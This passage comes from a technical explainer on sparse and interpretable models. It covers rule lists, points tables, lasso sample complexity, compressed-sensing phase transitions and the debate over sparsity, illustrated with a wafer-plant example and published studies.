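3. Count the errors on the samples that the rules now cover, as a share of all the training data, and add λ for each rule. Later rules can't change these predictions, so the total is a lower limit on the objective of every list that begins this way.
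4. If the limit is not below the best objective so far, discard the partial list and everything that could follow it. Otherwise give the remaining samples their most common label, update the best objective if the complete list improves on it, and put the partial list in a queue for extension.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has two rules and misclassifies 5% of the samples, giving an objective of 0.07. If a candidate rule misclassifies 6% of the samples by itself, any list that starts with it has an objective of at least 0.07, so CORELS can drop all of those lists. It also drops any rule that correctly classifies less than a fraction λ of the samples. When several partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best one.

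An empty queue proves that no other list made from the same candidates has a lower objective on the training data. The proof doesn't extend to new samples, but it shows whether a poor result comes from the search or from short rule lists in general.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. A typical rule list predicted a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On test data, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula and a questionnaire of over 130 questions. Random forests and the other methods tested showed no statistically significant improvement over the lists. All of these results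 are mediocre, since predicting no new charge for anyone would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that COMPAS's complexity did not make it more accurate on these data, but weaker evidence that three rules are enough elsewhere.

### Harvesting rules from many trees

RuleFit takes its rules from decision trees, which computers can grow quickly. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describe the procedure:

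1. Grow several hundred small trees, each on a different random part of the training data.
2. Turn every branching point and end point below the top of each tree into a rule, by joining the conditions on the path that leads there. A tree with six end points yields ten rules.
3. Treat each rule as a new feature, which is 1 for samples that meet its conditions and 0 for the rest.
4. Fit a lasso to these features, which gives most of the rules a weight of zero.

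The result is a weighted sum of rules, so a sample's score depends on all the rules that apply to it, not just the first.

Friedman and Popescu tested RuleFit on 100 artificial data sets, each with 10,000 samples and 40 features, and found it about as accurate as the best tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds of trees. But 500 trees yielded 5,000 rules, and the lasso typically kept about 500 of them. That is too many to read as a single model, so RuleFit ranks the rules by importance and the analyst reads those at the top. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) compared her own later implementation with the original on four benchmark data sets and found hers both sparser and more accurate. Its accuracy was similar to that of random forests, and it used fewer variables.

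### Searching for whole-number points

An analyst who wants a points table could fit a sparse regression to yes-or-no conditions and round the weights, but rounding can badly distort the model. Weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 become 0, 1 and 1, so the weakest condition disappears and the other two look equally important.

Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's RiskSLIM searches directly for the best whole-number points within a small range, such as −5 to 5. It minimises the logistic loss, a measure of error that is highest for confident wrong predictions, plus a penalty for each condition with non-zero points. The logistic loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function, which RiskSLIM approximates from below with flat planes. A mixed integer solver finds the best points table for this approximation. RiskSLIM then calculates the table's true loss, adds a plane that touches the bowl at that point, and runs the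 solver again. Each solver result gives a lower limit on the smallest possible sum of loss and penalties, and the best table found so far gives an upper limit. When the two limits meet, that table is provably optimal.

FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, omits the proof to save time. It first looks for a few conditions with decimal weights that predict well, and swaps conditions to collect other models that are almost as good. Then it multiplies the weights by various factors and rounds them to whole numbers. For example, multiplying 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 by 2.5 gives exactly 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted risks stay the same if the formula that converts the total into a risk first divides it by 2.5. When the results aren't whole numbers, FasterRisk rounds each weight up or down according to the effect on the loss. Because it produces several tables, the engineers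 can choose one whose conditions make sense to them.

### Keeping the rules that recur

A set of rules, like the lasso's list of sensors, can change when the data change only slightly. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, who observed that removing just 2–3% of the training data can produce quite a different decision tree. Optimal rule lists can be fairly stable when there is plenty of data. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping parts of the Florida data, each with over 6,000 people. Seven parts gave essentially the same three rules, and the other three added a fourth. The lists became longer and less consistent when λ was lower.

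SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) is a method designed for stability. Its lead author worked at the aerospace manufacturer Safran, and the motivating problem was a production line where engineers run an analysis repeatedly as new data arrive and distrust results that keep changing. Its starting point is a random forest, a large collection of trees in which each tree sees a random part of the samples and can choose among only a random selection of features at each branch. A forest normally averages the trees' predictions. SIRUS counts their rules instead:

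1. Allow the trees to split each feature only at a few fixed values, usually those that divide the training samples into tenths.
2. Grow several thousand trees, about ten times as many as an ordinary forest needs.
3. Calculate the share of trees in which each rule occurs, and keep the rules whose share is above a threshold.
4. Remove rules that merely combine more frequent ones.
5. Predict the average of the rates that the remaining rules assign to a sample.

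The fixed split values are essential because, without them, a tree that splits temperature at 80.1 °C and another that splits it at 80.3 °C would have no rule in common, even though the difference is immaterial. Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS will almost always give the same list for two independent batches of data if the batches are large enough. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed, small batch, so they also measured stability on 19 public data sets. They fitted two models to different parts of the same data and divided the number of shared rules by the average number of rules per model. A stability of 1 means the lists are identical. The following table averages their published results over the 19 data sets.

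| Method | Number of rules | Stability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, a standard decision tree | 9 | 0.51 | 81% |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 89% |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Random forest | – | – | 91% |

SIRUS is clearly the most stable of these rule methods, but the comparison overstates the stability of all of them because any two training sets shared 89% of their samples. Rules learned from two separate batches of wafers would presumably agree less. SIRUS's accuracy also varies, though Bénard and colleagues describe it as close to a random forest's. On a sonar data set with 208 samples and 60 features, the one most like the wafer plant's table, SIRUS had an AUC of 80%, compared with the forest's 93%, and a stability of only 0.55.

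SIRUS did better on SECOM, a public data set from a semiconductor production line with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 products, of which 104 failed the final test. Using six rules and five of the measurements, it had an AUC of 70%. A random forest had 71% and a pruned CART tree 52%, hardly better than guessing. On average, two SIRUS models shared four or five of their six rules.

One of those six rules puts a product in the high-risk group if measurement 60 is at least 5.51 or measurement 349 is at least 0.0356. This group contains 383 products, of which 16.4% failed, compared with 3.5% of the rest. An inspector who checked only this group would examine a quarter of the products and find about 63 of the 104 failures. The rule could help inspectors decide what to check first, but it can't replace the test. The public data identify the measurements only by number, so someone from that factory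 would have to judge whether the rule makes physical sense.

*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones, such as coating thickness. It reports rule lists that are about as accurate as those from other leading rule methods, but shorter and much more stable.

### Reading rules off a neural network

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) trains a small neural network and then converts it into rules. Each unit in the network's rule layer can use only a few yes-or-no features, and the network learns which ones. If a unit uses three features, they have eight possible combinations, so a program can record the unit's output for each combination in a truth table and reduce the table to a short logical formula. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these formulas and the original features.

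The formulas match the network exactly for combinations of inputs that occur in the training data. For any other combination, the program uses whichever output makes the formula shorter. In units with six inputs, this cuts the average formula from 19 conditions to 7. It is riskier with small datasets, because six yes-or-no features have 64 combinations and 70 wafers are unlikely to include them all. An engineer whose readings form a missing combination may then get an output based on formula length instead of data.

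Soegeng and colleagues tested TT-Sparse on 28 data sets, 14 with two classes, 7 with more than two and 7 with numerical outcomes. TT-Sparse had the best average AUC rank among the rule methods on both kinds of classification, but RuleFit ranked slightly better on numerical outcomes. On a version of the Florida data, TT-Sparse reached an AUC of 73.0% with nine conditions, while RuleFit reached 72.7% with 31. TabM, a black-box neural network for tables, reached 73.1%.

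TT-Sparse had a higher AUC than TabM on five of the 14 two-class data sets, four of which have about 1,000 samples or fewer. It sometimes fell far behind on larger data sets. When predicting forest types from map data, it used 194 conditions and had an AUC of 85.5%, compared with TabM's 98.0%. Soegeng and colleagues cite research with human readers as evidence that rule sets with more than 50 conditions become unintelligible, yet the TT-Sparse model they report exceeds 50 on ten of the 14 data sets. They left pretrained models out of the comparison, and they all work for a company that sells products based on TT-Sparse.

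### What short rules lose

A cut point turns a measurement into a yes or a no, so in the pump table 3.9 and 4.1 mm/s differ by 3 points, while 4.1 and 12 mm/s get the same score. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) measured how much this can reduce performance on four financial data sets. They started with a fitted equation that multiplies all the features together, each raised to its own power. They removed the features with small powers, then simplified the rest in two ways. The first was a directional rule, which uses each feature's exact value but keeps only whether the feature raises or lowers the risk. The second was a points table, which gives up to 5 points for each feature on the risky side of its median.

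The next table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure used for rare outcomes. It reflects what share of a model's alarms are correct as the model catches more of the real cases. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of real cases in the data.

| Data set | Features kept | Full equation | After removing features | Directional rule | Points table | Guessing |
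|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 6 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.101 |
| Online account fraud | 3 of 6 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.094 |
| Credit default | 12 of 26 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.221 |
| Card fraud | 3 of 30 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Removing features barely reduced performance, which supports the basic idea of sparse modelling. Splitting each remaining feature into two categories reduced it much more. In the card data, only about one payment in 600 is fraudulent, but a cut at the median puts half of all payments on the risky side of each condition. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cuts at the median to isolate the effect of losing the exact values. RiskSLIM or FasterRisk could choose among many cut points and fit the points to the data, so these figures don't show how well the best possible points table would do.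 The comparison also has no outside baseline, because every model in it derives from the same equation.

On average, the 36 people in their survey rated all the simplified forms easier to understand than the shortened equation. Those who worked in finance or risk usually preferred the directional rule for practical use, and AI researchers usually preferred the points table or a simple count of conditions. The respondents had not seen the accuracy figures.

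More cut points recover some of the lost information but make the model longer. If a pump's risk rises in a straight line as vibration increases, a single cut gives two steps, and the prediction can be wrong by up to a quarter of the range. Keeping the error within 5% of the range takes ten steps, or nine cuts, for this feature alone. Friedman and Popescu count such straight-line effects among the hardest for rules to approximate, especially when many features have them and the training data are few or noisy. They therefore let the lasso choose from the original features as well as the rules. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features, of which 5 had a strongly curved joint effect, 30 had straight-line effects and 65 had none. The combined model was more accurate than either rules or a weighted sum alone.

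Extra cut points also make an exact search much harder. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a worst-case limit on the number of partial lists CORELS has to visit, which grows exponentially with list length. Angelino and colleagues measured the effect on police records of street searches in New York, using 46 candidate conditions. With λ at 0.04, CORELS finished in 0.6 seconds and returned two rules. At 0.01 it took 70 seconds and returned three, and at 0.0025 it took 27 minutes and returned between six and ten. CORELS spent most of that time proving that its list was optimal, since even at the lowest λ it had found the best list within about a minute on average. In tests by Soegeng and colleagues, GOSDT, an exact method for sparse decision trees, ran out of memory on the forest data.

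The wafer plant has 300 readings. Nine cut points per reading, with a condition for each side of every cut, give 5,400 conditions and over 14 million pairs. The data sets in the CORELS experiments had at most about 190 candidate conditions. The engineers would therefore have to narrow the list first, using a lasso or their knowledge of the process, and any proof of optimality would apply only to the conditions they kept.

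## Why a sparse model can need fewer data, and when it does not

A model with 300 free weights can fit almost any 70 wafers, so the engineers learn very little from a perfect fit. A sparse model has fewer ways to fit by accident, so a good fit to the same wafers is better evidence of a real pattern. How much less data it needs depends on how few features matter, how strongly they are correlated and how noisy the outcomes are. Statisticians have worked out this relationship precisely enough to check one of the sellers' examples.

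### What sparsity saves in regression

Suppose the plant has thousands of wafers and 300 uncorrelated sensors, and wants to predict a coating's thickness, which is a weighted sum of the readings plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares estimates each weight with a small error, which adds about σ²/n to the average squared error of the predictions, where n is the number of wafers. With p features, these errors add about pσ²/n in total. The plant's 300 sensors therefore add about 300σ²/n, even if 296 of the readings have no effect.

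If the engineers knew which four readings mattered, they could fit only those and pay 4σ²/n. The lasso has to find them, and the search has a price. Some irrelevant readings will happen to line up with the noise, and λ has to be high enough to remove them. The strongest of p such coincidences usually stays below √(2 ln p) standard errors, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 3.4 for 300 readings. But soft thresholding at this level also shrinks each relevant weight by 3.4 standard errors, and the squared shrinkage adds 2 ln p × σ²/n to the error. With s relevant features, the total is roughly

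s (1 + 2 ln p) σ² / n

For four relevant readings out of 300, this is about 50σ²/n, so the lasso needs a sixth as many wafers as least squares for the same accuracy. If the engineers install another 300 useless sensors, the least-squares error doubles, while the lasso's rises from about 50σ²/n to 55σ²/n.

The lasso's advantage over least squares shrinks as more features matter. With λ set this high, the lasso does no better than least squares once about 24 of the 300 readings are relevant, although a lower λ would weaken this effect. A tiny sample can also be insufficient even when the model is sparse. At 70 wafers the formula gives 0.7σ², so errors in the weights add 70% to the unavoidable noise. This estimate is optimistic, because 300 readings can't all be uncorrelated across 70 wafers.

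Peter Bickel, Ya'acov Ritov and Alexandre Tsybakov proved in 2009 that the lasso's prediction error can fall in proportion to s log p / n even when features are correlated, provided the data can still distinguish between small groups of features. Readings from two almost identical thermometers would violate this condition. Without such a condition, the bound on the error falls only in proportion to the square root of log p / n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

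The sparsity can be approximate, because dropping a feature with a small weight adds little error, but many small effects can add up. If the noise variance is 1 and each of the other 296 readings has a weight of 0.05, ignoring them all adds 0.74 to the squared error, about three-quarters as much as the noise does. Yet the engineers would need about 4,600 wafers before one of these weights typically reached 3.4 standard errors.

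### Finding the right features takes more samples

An engineer looking for the cause of a fault needs the right features as well as good predictions. In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright (2006) calculated how many samples the lasso needs to select exactly the relevant features, with the correct signs. If the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the outcomes are noisy, the lasso almost always succeeds in large problems when

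n > 2s ln(p − s) + s + 1

and almost always fails when n is smaller. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the success rate rose rapidly from zero around this threshold.

For Someda's example of 20 relevant features out of 1,000, the first term of the formula gives about 275 samples, and the whole formula gives 297. With the example's 100 noisy samples, the lasso could reliably find at most six relevant features. The wafer plant has 70 training wafers, more than the 51 samples the formula gives for finding four readings out of 300. But its sensors are correlated, and its outcomes are yes-or-no verdicts that include only seven defects.

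Wainwright's theorem has two further conditions. The relevant weights must be large enough that the penalty does not shrink them to zero, and the relevant features must not predict an irrelevant one too well. For example, suppose high temperature and high pressure both cause defects. A pump's power draw does not itself cause defects, but on a standardised scale it equals 0.6 times temperature plus 0.6 times pressure, plus some variation of its own. One unit of weight on power draw can then replace a total of 1.2 units on temperature and pressure, which lowers the penalty. The lasso will therefore tend to include power draw however many wafers the engineers collect.

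Finding a sparse model's weights is easier when the data have no noise. As in compressed sensing, engineers can look for the weights that reproduce the outcomes exactly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe a sharp boundary between the problems that this method solves and those it doesn't.

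*Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, by Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), gives a formula for this boundary that can be read as adding up the samples each feature uses. Their algorithm estimates all the weights repeatedly. In each round, the remaining errors in the other weights act like random noise in each estimate, and soft thresholding removes most of that noise. In Someda's example, the best threshold is about 1.75 standard deviations of the noise. Each relevant feature then uses 1 + 1.75², or about 4.06, samples, and each irrelevant one about 0.0235. The errors shrink to zero only if the total is less than the number of samples. Here, the total is 20 × 4.06 + 980 × 0.0235, or about 104, so the example, with 100 samples, lies just outside the boundary. Those 100 samples would be enough for 18 relevant features. The boundary is blurred in problems of this size, so exact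 recovery would still succeed in some trials.

The following table shows how much the answer depends on the conditions. In every row, the task is to find 20 relevant features among 1,000.

| Conditions | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| No noise, solving for all 1,000 weights | 1,000 |
| No noise, trying every set of 20 features | 41 |
| No noise, smallest sum of absolute weights | about 104 |
| The same, with all weights known to be non-negative | about 88 |
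| Noise, lasso | about 297 |

The figure of 41 comes from a general result in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, by Donoho and Tanner (2005). It has little practical use, because reaching it would mean trying about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets. The same paper gives a simpler rule, 2s ln(p/n), for the smallest-sum method when features vastly outnumber samples. Here the rule gives 92 samples, which would put Someda's example just inside the boundary, but the exact curve is more reliable.

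The noise-free boundary also affects how well the lasso predicts from noisy data. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010) reports simulations with 150 samples and 1,500 features, using weights chosen to be nearly the hardest for the lasso. With about 14 relevant features, half the number at the boundary, errors in the weights would add roughly 1.3 times the noise variance to the squared error of new predictions. With 27, just inside the boundary, they would add almost 13 times the noise variance. Beyond the boundary, the paper's partly heuristic theory puts no limit on the worst-case error.

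By Wainwright's formula, identifying those 14 features exactly takes about 220 samples. With 150, the lasso could therefore keep its prediction error within bounds and still select the wrong features. That may be enough data for a factory that only wants an alarm, but not for one that wants to know which pump to repair.

Performance can also collapse abruptly near the boundary. Donoho and Tanner describe an earlier experiment with 200 features and noisy outcomes, in which the analyst builds a model by adding the most useful remaining feature at each step. The model's error rose suddenly at roughly the same boundary. In their own experiments, they solved almost three million noise-free problems using several kinds of random data, and the boundary hardly moved. None of these data resemble readings from factory sensors that warm up and cool down together, so the plant can't assume its boundary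 is in the same place.

### The same saving for rules

For rule lists, the saving comes from counting the possible models. Suppose the engineers write down one rule list before seeing any data. Its error rate on n samples is like the result of a poll, and the chance that its true error rate is higher by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If they instead choose from a collection H of |H| lists, the chance that any of them is misleading by that much is at most |H| times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of

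√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every list's true error rate is at most its training error rate plus the margin, so the bound holds for whichever list the algorithm picks.

With 46 candidate conditions, there are 91,080 ordered lists of three conditions. Each rule, and the final "otherwise", can predict either outcome, so there are about 1.5 million possible lists of at most three rules. Rounding up to 2 million and setting δ to 0.05 gives a margin of 13 percentage points with 500 samples and 4 points with 5,000. A list that misclassifies 5% of 500 training samples therefore has a true error rate of at most about 18%, with 95% confidence.

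A much larger search can increase the margin only modestly because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Nine cut points per sensor would give the wafer plant 5,400 conditions and about 2.5 trillion possible lists of three rules, but the margin at 500 samples would rise only from 13 to 18 points. Allowing ten rules from the original 46 conditions instead would raise it to 22 points. Regression follows the same pattern, since there are at most pˢ ways to choose s features out of p, and the logarithm of pˢ is s log p.

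These guarantees are still weak for a factory with few samples. With 70 wafers, the margin for 2 million lists is 35 percentage points, while labelling every wafer sound gives an error rate of only 10%. Even with 500 wafers, a list isn't guaranteed to improve on that rate unless it makes almost no training errors. If it makes none, a stronger bound applies, and its true error rate is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is 3.5% for 500 wafers and 25% for 70.

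The bounds are conservative, and the actual gap between training and test error is often much smaller. They also assume that the engineers chose the candidate conditions without looking at the outcomes, and that new wafers come from the same process as the old ones. A small margin does not guarantee an accurate model. If no short list of conditions predicts defects well, the engineers can learn this from 5,000 wafers, but they will need another kind of model.

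### Why a black hole is an easier case

Producing the first picture of a black hole was a problem unusually well suited to sparse modelling. Astronomers used the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, to observe the galaxy M87 in 2017, and published the image in 2019. Each pair of dishes measures part of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The equation linking the image to the measurements is therefore known from physics, so the astronomers don't have to learn it from examples.

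The network had too few dishes to determine the image, so infinitely many images matched the measurements. As Obuchi and Kabashima (2021) explain in *スパースモデリングと情報統計力学*, a Japanese overview of the theory, assuming that the image is sparse in a suitable representation made the problem solvable in practice. They add that such an assumption needs separate testing. The astronomers tested theirs on simulated observations, for which they knew the correct image, and on data from calibration objects. They could check, for example, whether the method turned a plain disc into a ring. Other methods, including one that radio astronomers had used for decades, also produced a ring from the real data.

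In a factory, the readings are known, but no comparable equation relates them to defects. The idea that defects depend on a weighted sum of the readings is only a convenient guess. For example, a sudden jump in temperature may do damage that no weighted sum of average temperatures can represent.

The engineers also don't know the correct answer for any of their data, but they can imitate part of the astronomers' test. They could keep the real sensor readings, pick four sensors and some weights at random, and generate artificial defects from them. If the lasso rarely finds the four sensors, 70 wafers with these correlations are too few. If it usually finds them, the sample may be large enough, but the test can't show that real defects depend on only four sensors.

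The two cases also differ in why data are missing. The astronomers know which measurements they lack, because the positions of the dishes and the rotation of the Earth determine the gaps. In a factory, a reading may be missing because of its own value. Kraljevski and colleagues give the example of a temperature sensor that fails whenever the temperature leaves its operating range. The wafers made at those moments may be the ones that would have revealed the fault.

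### Are real problems sparse?

The main objection to sparse modelling is that many outcomes have a large number of small causes. Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri examined this objection in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, which first circulated in 2017. Their model has one parameter for the share of variables that matter and another for how strongly to shrink the weights of those variables. Both are estimated from the data, so the result can be a few strong effects, many weak ones or something in between.

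Researchers tested whether sparse models suited six economic data sets: US industrial production, economic growth across countries, the overall return on the US stock market, differences in returns between individual stocks, crime rates in US states, and court rulings on government seizure of private property. Only the crime data clearly favoured a sparse model. In the other five cases, the evidence was spread over many models, often with many variables. The researchers concluded that analysts should not simply assume sparsity in economic data.

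*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) disputes this result. It repeats the analysis with different priors, the model's starting assumptions about likely weights, and finds that the degree of sparsity changes with them. This weakens the claim that the economy is dense but doesn't show that the economy is sparse. If the answer depends on the prior, the data contain too little information to settle the question. A short list of variables is then hard to treat as a discovery, because it may partly reflect the method's assumptions.

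Michal Kolesár, Ulrich Müller and Sebastian Roelsgaard show in *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) that a model's sparsity can depend on how the analyst codes the features. Suppose the wafer plant has five polishing machines, and only machine C causes extra defects. Analysts usually pick one machine as the baseline and give each of the others a yes-or-no feature. Only C needs a non-zero weight if machine A is the baseline, but all four other machines need one if C is the baseline. Least squares makes the same predictions either way, but a sparse method may not.

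In three economic applications, such arbitrary choices moved estimates based on sparsity by two standard errors or more. Tests that compared these estimates with least squares also tended to reject the sparsity assumption. Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless the number of features is close to or exceeds the number of samples. The wafer plant has 300 readings and only 70 wafers, so it can't use least squares unless its engineers first narrow the readings down to, say, ten.

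Defenders of sparsity reply that the assumption is useful even when it may be false. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman argue in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* that an analyst should choose a method that works well in sparse problems, since no method works well in dense ones. For example, an engineer with 70 wafers loses little by ignoring the 296 readings with weights of 0.05, because she would need thousands of wafers to estimate their effects.

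The argument is convincing when the many small effects are separate, but much less so when the features share a common cause. Suppose 20 thermometers measure the same chamber, and each has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A model that selects one thermometer has the same 1 °C error. A model that averages all 20 reduces it to about 0.22 °C, without needing to estimate 20 separate effects. Ridge regression tends to share weight among similar features, so it can benefit from this averaging even with few samples. Dense models can therefore also predict well from small data when features are redundant, as factory sensors often are.

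Engineers at a plant can test the sparsity assumption by fitting both ridge regression and the lasso and comparing their errors on new wafers. If ridge regression is clearly better, they have reason to distrust the lasso's short list of sensors, or at least to treat each sensor on it as representing a group. But with 30 test wafers and three defects, only a very large difference would be convincing.

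### What the sample count leaves out

Whether a problem is sparse also depends on the features people construct. The equation for the filmed pendulum, for example, is simple only when written in terms of the pendulum's angle. Engineers often know which quantity to calculate, and this knowledge can replace many samples.

Consider a pump bearing with eight balls and a damaged spot on its outer ring. A sensor records 10,000 vibration readings in one second. The damage affects the readings throughout the recording, and the timing of the impacts differs from one recording to the next, so no short list of raw readings will reveal it. But an engineer can calculate how often the balls hit the spot:

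impacts per second = (number of balls / 2) × shaft turns per second × (1 − ball diameter / pitch diameter)

The pitch diameter is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. If the shaft turns 25 times a second and the balls' diameter is a fifth of the pitch diameter, there are 80 impacts per second. The engineer can then replace the 10,000 readings with one feature, the strength of the pulse that repeats 80 times a second.

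A model that uses this feature might need only 20 recordings to choose an alarm level. A seller could truthfully say the model learned from 20 samples, but it also relies on the bearing's dimensions and on established mechanics. A neural network trained from scratch on the raw recordings would have to learn to detect the pulse. If it needed 2,000 recordings, much of the difference would come from the feature rather than from sparsity. A fair comparison would also give the network the engineer's feature. Pretrained models also complicate the count, because they have already learned from other data.

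Knowledge built into a feature can also be wrong or incomplete. Damage to the same bearing's inner ring would produce 120 impacts per second, and a model that receives only the strength of the 80-per-second pulse could miss it. The raw recording contains the evidence, but the engineer's feature leaves it out. Designing features also takes skilled people's time, which may cost the factory more than collecting extra samples.

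Engineers may also use the samples to design a feature. Suppose they try 50 versions of a simple alarm rule on the same 100 wafers and keep the best. At 95% confidence, the margin between training and true error is 12 points for a single rule fixed in advance and 19 points for the best of 50. Someone who hears only about the final rule can't know to use the wider margin, so the engineers should report how many versions they tried or test the winner on wafers that played no part in the design.

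## Accuracy on small tables and factory measurements

A sparse model that needs few samples is still a poor choice if another model predicts better from the same data. Cynthia Rudin argues this seldom happens with structured data, meaning tables whose columns each measure something meaningful, such as pressure or income. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she wrote that once analysts have prepared such data well, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. Boosted trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability.

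Rudin adds that a readable model helps analysts notice mistakes in their data, so the next version may be more accurate than a black box would have been. Benchmarks rarely test this because they fit each model once to a finished table. Her claim about accuracy on a finished table is easier to check. The three-rule lists that matched random forests on the Florida court records support it, but every method predicts poorly from those records.

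### Why a simple near-best model may exist

Several models usually fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

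When a larger share of the models in a large, complicated class is near-best, at least one simple model is more likely to be among them. Suppose the class contains 5,000 simple models, each as likely to be near-best as any other model. If one in every 1,000 models is near-best, the chance that none of the simple ones is near-best is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If only one in a million is near-best, that chance rises to 99.5%.

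Simple models are not a random sample, though, and they may all fail at the same thing, such as following a curve. Another version of the argument therefore relies on how close the models' predictions are. If every complicated model has a simple one that makes similar predictions, then the best model does too, and the simple model's error can't be much higher. This version doesn't need simple models to be a random sample, but it assumes much of what the engineers want to find out, which is whether a simple model can predict nearly as well as a complicated one.

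Semenova and colleagues also compared several learning methods on dozens of public data sets. For each data set, they sampled decision trees at random to estimate the share of possible models that were nearly as accurate as the best one. Where this share was large, simple and complicated methods tended to be about equally accurate. This sometimes happened where the share was small too, so a small share did not indicate whether the methods would differ in accuracy.

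Noise makes a simple model more likely to be good enough. Semenova, Parr, Rudin and Harry Chen explain why in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noisy labels make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next. Complicated models are affected most, because they can fit the noise, so cross-validation leads the analyst to choose a simpler class. Within that class, a larger share of the models performs almost as well as the best one. For example, if the wafer inspectors' verdicts were wrong at random one time in ten, even a perfect model would appear to err on 10% of wafers. With 30 test wafers, that figure has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so the engineers could hardly distinguish the perfect model from one that appears to err on 15%.

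None of this guarantees the wafer plant a usable model. The simplest near-best model might need 40 readings, which is too many for a person to take in, or the search for it might never finish. The analyst also has to decide how close to the best a model must be, and a difference of two points may be expensive if every missed defect ends up in a customer's device. The argument has another gap, which matters more now than it did in 2019. A Rashomon set holds models of one kind, judged on one table, so a model that has already learned from other data can lie outside the set and outperform every model in it.

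### Studies in which the sparse model won

*Sparse modeling for small data* (Haraguchi, Igarashi and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the most detailed comparisons on very small data. Chemists at Keio University and the University of Tsukuba split layered crystals into sheets a few atoms thick by leaving them in a liquid for five days. They wanted to know which combinations of crystal, liquid and the organic molecules between the layers work best. They predicted the yield of sheets using 30 samples, their size using 48, and the spread of sizes using 54, starting with 33 to 37 features for each outcome.

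A sparse regression method and the chemists' own knowledge cut these lists to between 15 and 18 features. A computer then fitted a weighted sum to every possible combination, up to about 260,000 of them, and sorted the results by cross-validation error. The chemists looked at which features recurred in the good models and chose those that made chemical sense. Two remained for yield, eight for size and five for the spread. The yield model is

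yield (%) = 34.07 + 35.00 × (hydrogen bonding of the liquid) − 32.33 × (mismatch between the liquid and the molecules)

with both features standardised. A chemist can read it as advice to choose a liquid that forms strong hydrogen bonds and has solubility properties similar to those of the molecules between the layers.

The chemists tested their sparse models by running new experiments under the conditions with the highest and lowest predicted values. They counted a prediction as successful if it fell on the same side of a threshold as the measurement, such as a yield above or below 30%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

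| Outcome | Training samples | New experiments | Sparse model | Support vector regression | Random forest | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 30 | 79 | 73% | 42% | 32% | 73% |
| Size | 48 | 64 | 77% | 64% | 70% | 58% |
| Spread of sizes | 54 | 43 | 95% | 93% | 77% | 60% |

The yield model was no more accurate than always predicting a low yield, but it was useful. Yields exceeded 30% in 20 of the 40 conditions it classified as high-yield, compared with one of the 39 it classified as low-yield. A chemist who followed its predictions would have wasted far fewer five-day experiments.

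The test is less fair to the other methods because the experiments were chosen using the sparse model. The sparse model's predictions all lay far from the threshold, while the other methods' predictions could fall close to it. However, this choice may have inflated the sparse model's numerical errors, which were not always the lowest, because a model's most extreme predictions are often its most exaggerated. Haraguchi and colleagues also pooled all the data and divided them into ten parts, which gave similar overall results, but they kept the features they had chosen earlier using some of the same samples.

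The study is better evidence for the chemists' judgement than for sparsity. The ordinary lasso, which selected 13 to 16 features automatically, predicted the new experiments less well than the chemists' models. The neural network, which had a single hidden layer, received all the original features and was never tested with only the two that the chemists had picked, so the comparison can't separate the value of a small model from the value of good features.

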